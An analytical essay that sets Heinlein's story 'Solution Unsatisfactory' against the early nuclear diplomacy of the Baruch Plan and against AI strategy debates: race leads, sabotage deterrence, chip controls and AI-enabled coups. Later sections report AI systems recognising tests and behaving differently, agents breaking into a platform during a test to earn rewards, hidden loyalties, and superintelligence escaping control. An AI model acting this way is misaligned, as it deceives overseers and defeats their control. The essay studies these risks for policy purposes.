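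The government first tried something closer to the secretary of labor's proposal. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, beginning with the mines. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

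The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. It also refused to give up its veto or accept such intrusive inspection. Each government had an obvious interest in the order it preferred, since under Baruch's plan the Americans would keep their bombs while everyone else submitted to control, and under the Soviet plan they would disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Stalin's bomb project was already under way. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

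The failure of the Baruch Plan gives Manning some support, since the Soviet Union, the most important rival, turned down a voluntary scheme. But Baruch's offer was a poor test of what a more generous one could have achieved. The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks and tested two of them in the Pacific in July 1946.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to pursue the secretary of labor's goal by Manning's method. In an October 1946 article, he argued for pressing the Soviet Union to join an international government that controlled atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet Union to give way because only the United States had the bomb. In a 1959 BBC interview, Russell confirmed that he had been prepared for war if the Soviet Union kept refusing, explaining that a threat is useless unless the person making it is willing to carry it out.

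President Truman never adopted such a policy. His administration had moral objections, and in 1950 Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. It also had practical objections. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. The American monopoly on the bomb was therefore a much smaller advantage than a monopoly on Heinlein's dust, so we can learn only a little from Truman's restraint about what a government would do with a real equivalent of Manning's weapon.

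### More than eighty years without nuclear war

The world has had at least two nuclear powers, if not coequals, since August 1949, and it now has nine. None of them has used a nuclear weapon in war since then. If Manning meant that a war with such weapons must follow quickly once several countries have them, he was wrong about the bomb.

It is hard to say how wrong the story was about the danger of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, p, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be (1 − p)^81. With p at 10 per cent, this is about 1 in 5,000, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. With p at 1 per cent, it is 44 per cent, so the absence of nuclear war would be unsurprising, even though a 1 per cent annual risk makes war more likely than not within seventy years. The actual risk has varied a great deal. President Kennedy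 put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

The record also provides little evidence about a weapon that small groups could make, the part of Manning's fear that deterrence doesn't address. Nobody has yet had to live with a weapon as deadly and as easy to make as the dust. Radioactive sources are common in hospitals and industry, and Potter and colleagues find that no terrorist has carried out a successful dirty-bomb attack, but they also think such a device would be unlikely to kill large numbers of people.

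After Hiroshima, Heinlein wrote nine articles about the danger of atomic weapons. He later said that he had "never worked harder on any writing", but magazines turned nearly all of them down. In "The Last Days of the United States" he called for a world organisation strong enough to forbid national armaments and police the planet. "How to Be a Survivor" gave readers advice in case nobody built one. By 1958 his views had changed greatly, and he paid for a newspaper advertisement attacking a campaign to stop nuclear tests. He argued that the Soviet Union could not be trusted and that Americans should risk war rather than give in to it. He reprinted both articles and the advertisement alongside the story in *Expanded Universe* in 1980.

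## What does the story show about a decisive advantage from AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Writers on AI have rarely mentioned "Solution Unsatisfactory," and only briefly. The closest thing to a citation is in Gwern's *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (2014), in which a country called Nacirema invents a powerful technology and uses it abroad with horrific results. A famous scientist advises the government to threaten its main rival with destruction unless it accepts inspections. The politicians do nothing, and the rival copies the technology in half the expected time.

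At the end of the parable, Gwern reveals that Nacirema is the United States of the 1940s, that the technology is nuclear fission, and that Heinlein was one of the science fiction writers who had foreseen the danger. He doesn't name the Heinlein story he means, though "Solution Unsatisfactory" is the obvious candidate. Gwern wrote the parable for a planned essay on AI safety, to show that governments may ignore an extreme danger even after years of good warning.

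The scientist, John von Neumann, gives much the same advice as Manning. (The real von Neumann favoured a surprise attack, according to William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.) One reader objected that the United States would have had to inspect every rival, every would-be rival and its own allies for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous, which might be forever. Someone replied, as Manning would have, that inspectors could watch a few chokepoints, such as uranium ore and centrifuges, and leave most people alone.

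Other writers on AI strategy make arguments like Manning's, but they draw on nuclear history rather than Heinlein. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in the nuclear past and found that much of their value doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Deterrence theory gives people terms for describing rivalry, and failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid. Knowing that serious people once proposed international ownership of uranium mines makes equally drastic ideas about AI sound less absurd. Differences can also be useful if they explain why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

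### How long would a lead last?

Manning has about ninety days before other countries can make their own dust. In late 2026, the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the strongest public American models by some months. The real gap may be wider, because companies do not have to release their strongest models.

AI is easier to copy than the dust in one respect. A spy who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, has the finished model and needs only computers to run it, while a spy who learned how to make the dust would still need a laboratory, uranium and some weeks of work. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that nuclear technology has no direct counterpart to this. Toby Ord, whom Hatz also reviews, expects that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, leaving rival teams close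 behind.

However, a rival who matches what the leader had six months ago may still be behind in ways that matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research and accelerate progress, so that even a small lead would grow too large for anyone to close.

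If AI progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months could be trivial one year and enormous the next. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability every d months, and a rival follows the same path L months later. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival's. If the rival is six months behind and ability doubles once a year, the ratio is only about 1.4. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead gives a ratio of 64. These numbers are invented, and ability isn't really a single quantity.

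The dust needs no such acceleration, because it is decisive against any city once the laboratory has enough of it, and a better dust would add little. The leader in AI would have to turn its AI's intelligence into weapons, factories and defences before it had anything comparable, and a rival could use that time to respond.

### Acting first

Manning concludes that the United States must use its lead before it disappears. In a comment on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the economist James Miller quoted a passage from his book *Singularity Rising* that describes a similar temptation. He wrote that the first country to build an obedient "ultra-AI" would instantly be able to end its rivals' AI projects. Countries that knew this might race at full speed, even if they understood that haste could produce an AI that destroyed the world.

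In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues set it out, the leader could stop all other AI programmes by threats or force. This is close to the Peace Proclamation, with data centres in place of aircraft. Some supporters of an American lead propose gentler terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China and others a share of AI's benefits and a promise of non-interference in their affairs if they accepted limits on AI.

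In the peace treaties, Manning and the President also promise restraint. But rivals know that a promise from a country about to become all-powerful depends on its future leaders choosing to keep it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz also covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead the same way.

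A government that expects an ultimatum has a reason to strike before it arrives. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

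The Eurasian Union's attack has the same motive, since its leaders strike while they still have the aircraft to do it. But the attack comes far too late to work as deterrence, and by then the Union can only attack cities. Nothing in the story suggests that its leaders knew about the Maryland laboratory in time to sabotage it, so the Americans had no reason to fear sabotage when they began making dust.

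MAIM therefore depends on learning of a rival's project in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that governments can count on this. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. They argue that deterrence by sabotage is stable only while each government can see its rivals' projects and damage them. Both conditions probably hold while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they might not last. Security would also have to be good enough to keep the technology from terrorists but poor enough to let foreign saboteurs in.

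*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives other reasons for doubt. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Either country might risk war if its rival's AI were plainly improving itself at runaway speed. But by then that AI might already be good at defending itself, so the threat of sabotage could become believable only when sabotage was least likely to work.

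Manning knows how many units of dust he has and roughly how many people each will kill. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way generals count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. So two governments could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

### Chips in place of uranium

In the story, Manning's police watch uranium and aircraft. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced computer chips. They are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas data and algorithms can be sent as files. Mauricio Baker, whose analysis of arms control Hatz discusses, thinks inspectors could verify AI agreements about as well as past nuclear ones if they focused on hardware and developed their methods early. But chips aren't radioactive, so nobody can build a detector like the story's "weasel" to find them from a distance.

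Better algorithms pose a more serious problem, because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. Suppose inspectors look for training runs of 10^26 arithmetic operations or more, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). After three years, a developer could match the original model with about 5 × 10^23 operations, less than half a per cent of the original amount. The inspectors would have to lower their threshold every year, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses and universities under surveillance, a step towards the detailed policing that Campbell feared.

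Chip controls would still have some use, because a government that wanted millions of AI workers would need a great many chips to run them. The controls might keep a large rival from competing for dominance long after they had stopped working against a small group that wanted one dangerous model.

Manning's other remedy was to ground the world's aircraft, but AI would be much harder to take out of use. *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), treats AI as affecting military deterrence, the resources behind national power, and governments' ability to understand what is happening around them. A country that gave up AI would lose the benefits in all three areas, along with part of its defence against other people's AI.

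The secretary of labor's idea of shared control resembles the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, in which the American government realises that it cannot control AI while racing China, and the two countries agree to regulate it jointly. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement in June 2026. That makes the plan look unlikely for now, but Manning's cabinet never made the secretary's offer, so the story gives no evidence that a rival would refuse it.

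### A coup without pilots

Manning takes power with six bombers, and he depends on pilots to fly them. If the pilots had landed, the President would have won. The Lisbon wing revolts, so even a force that Manning and the old President picked by hand does not obey automatically.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but advanced AI could do the work instead. A head of government might openly deploy military AI that obeyed only one person, or a developer might secretly build such loyalty into systems that the army later bought. A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan a takeover. The three researchers want developers to train AI to refuse to help with takeovers,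 independent experts to check systems for hidden loyalties, and armies to avoid depending on a single supplier.

The story understates one danger from AI, because its dictator, Manning, still depends on other people. If he had machines that obeyed him, he would not need a Patrol of foreigners, twenty years of schools or anyone's good opinion. He would also have less to fear from his weak heart, since the machines could pass to a successor whom no human pilot would have followed.

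Screening AI systems for hidden loyalties might not work any better than screening the Patrol's pilots did. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently during them. A system with a hidden loyalty could therefore pass the screening.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, says that people who control AI in name but cannot exercise that control have already lost it. In the story, the new President looks out of the window and learns that he controls the Patrol only in name.

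Barnett and Scher list "authoritarian power grabs" among the dangers of an American national project to take control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of a bad and lasting political order as high under such a project and still medium under the plan they favour, an internationally agreed halt. A body able to halt AI everywhere would need considerable power and would itself need oversight.

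AI might also ease the custody problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms agreements and let countries make binding commitments. An AI guardian that reliably kept to a narrow task, such as preventing anyone from building forbidden weapons, would resemble the incorruptible aliens in Smith's stories. But people would have to know that the AI was reliable before they handed over the weapons, and nobody can yet establish that.

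### Where AI differs from the dust

Heinlein's dust is dangerous even to the side that holds it, and it kills Karst and eventually DeFries. But it has no aims of its own, so whoever has the canisters decides where it goes. An AI system can act on aims that its owner did not intend, so the country that wins the race to build one may not control it.

Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in. Rendall and colleagues cite this investigation as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards.

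They count losing control of AI as the third danger of a race, after falling behind a rival and starting a war. Heinlein's characters face only the first two. This affects Manning's whole argument, because he can assume that getting the weapon first at least puts it in American hands. If an AI project cuts its safety work to stay ahead, winning may be as bad as losing. *The three main doctrines* distinguishes the dominance doctrine from the "extinction doctrine" by the belief that the winner will keep control. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect superintelligence to escape human control altogether.

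Private companies also lead AI development, whereas Manning's laboratory belongs to the army. Ferguson describes two races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with hardly any regulation of either. A company might therefore hold a lead in AI before any government had decided what to do with it. The companies sell much of what they make, so their rivals can study it. AI may also never have a demonstration like the destruction of Berlin in the story. Several of the works in Hatz's review point out that Hiroshima gave governments a common understanding of nuclear danger, and that they have no such agreement about AI.

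An AI lead might also never become decisive. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone a weapon that beats all others. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. New inventions also must be procured and produced, which could slow a leader down. Heinlein rules all this out by writing a story in which nobody finds any defence against the dust. With AI, whether a defence exists is one of the main points in dispute, and AI itself may help to provide one.

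### Is one dominant power inevitable?

Manning believes somebody will end up using the threat of the dust to control everyone else, so it had better be the Americans. Some people who expect very powerful AI reason in a similar way. They think a lasting balance would need endless luck, because hostile powers would have to keep improving their AI for generations without any of them gaining a large enough lead to disarm the others, or any power that did gain one would have to decline to use it. They also point out that the Holy Roman Empire had about 300 states in 1648, and that far fewer countries cover the same land today.

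Sceptics suspect that one controlling power is simply easier to imagine than a balance among many. They cite Russell, who predicted in 1951 that by the end of the century humanity would probably have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under a single government. None of these happened. Russell's defenders say that he expected military technology to keep advancing quickly, but nobody built a reliable defence against a large missile attack. If AI brings back rapid military progress, the balance could still collapse. That is a reasonable warning, but it only partly excuses Russell, who expected the quarrels of his own time to lead to atomic war once the Soviet Union had enough bombs.

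Heinlein's drafting is a small example of what the sceptics have in mind. In Campbell's outline, nobody controls the dust. Heinlein changed this to a monopoly because he needed a plot that could centre on one small group of characters, and he did not claim that a monopoly was more likely.
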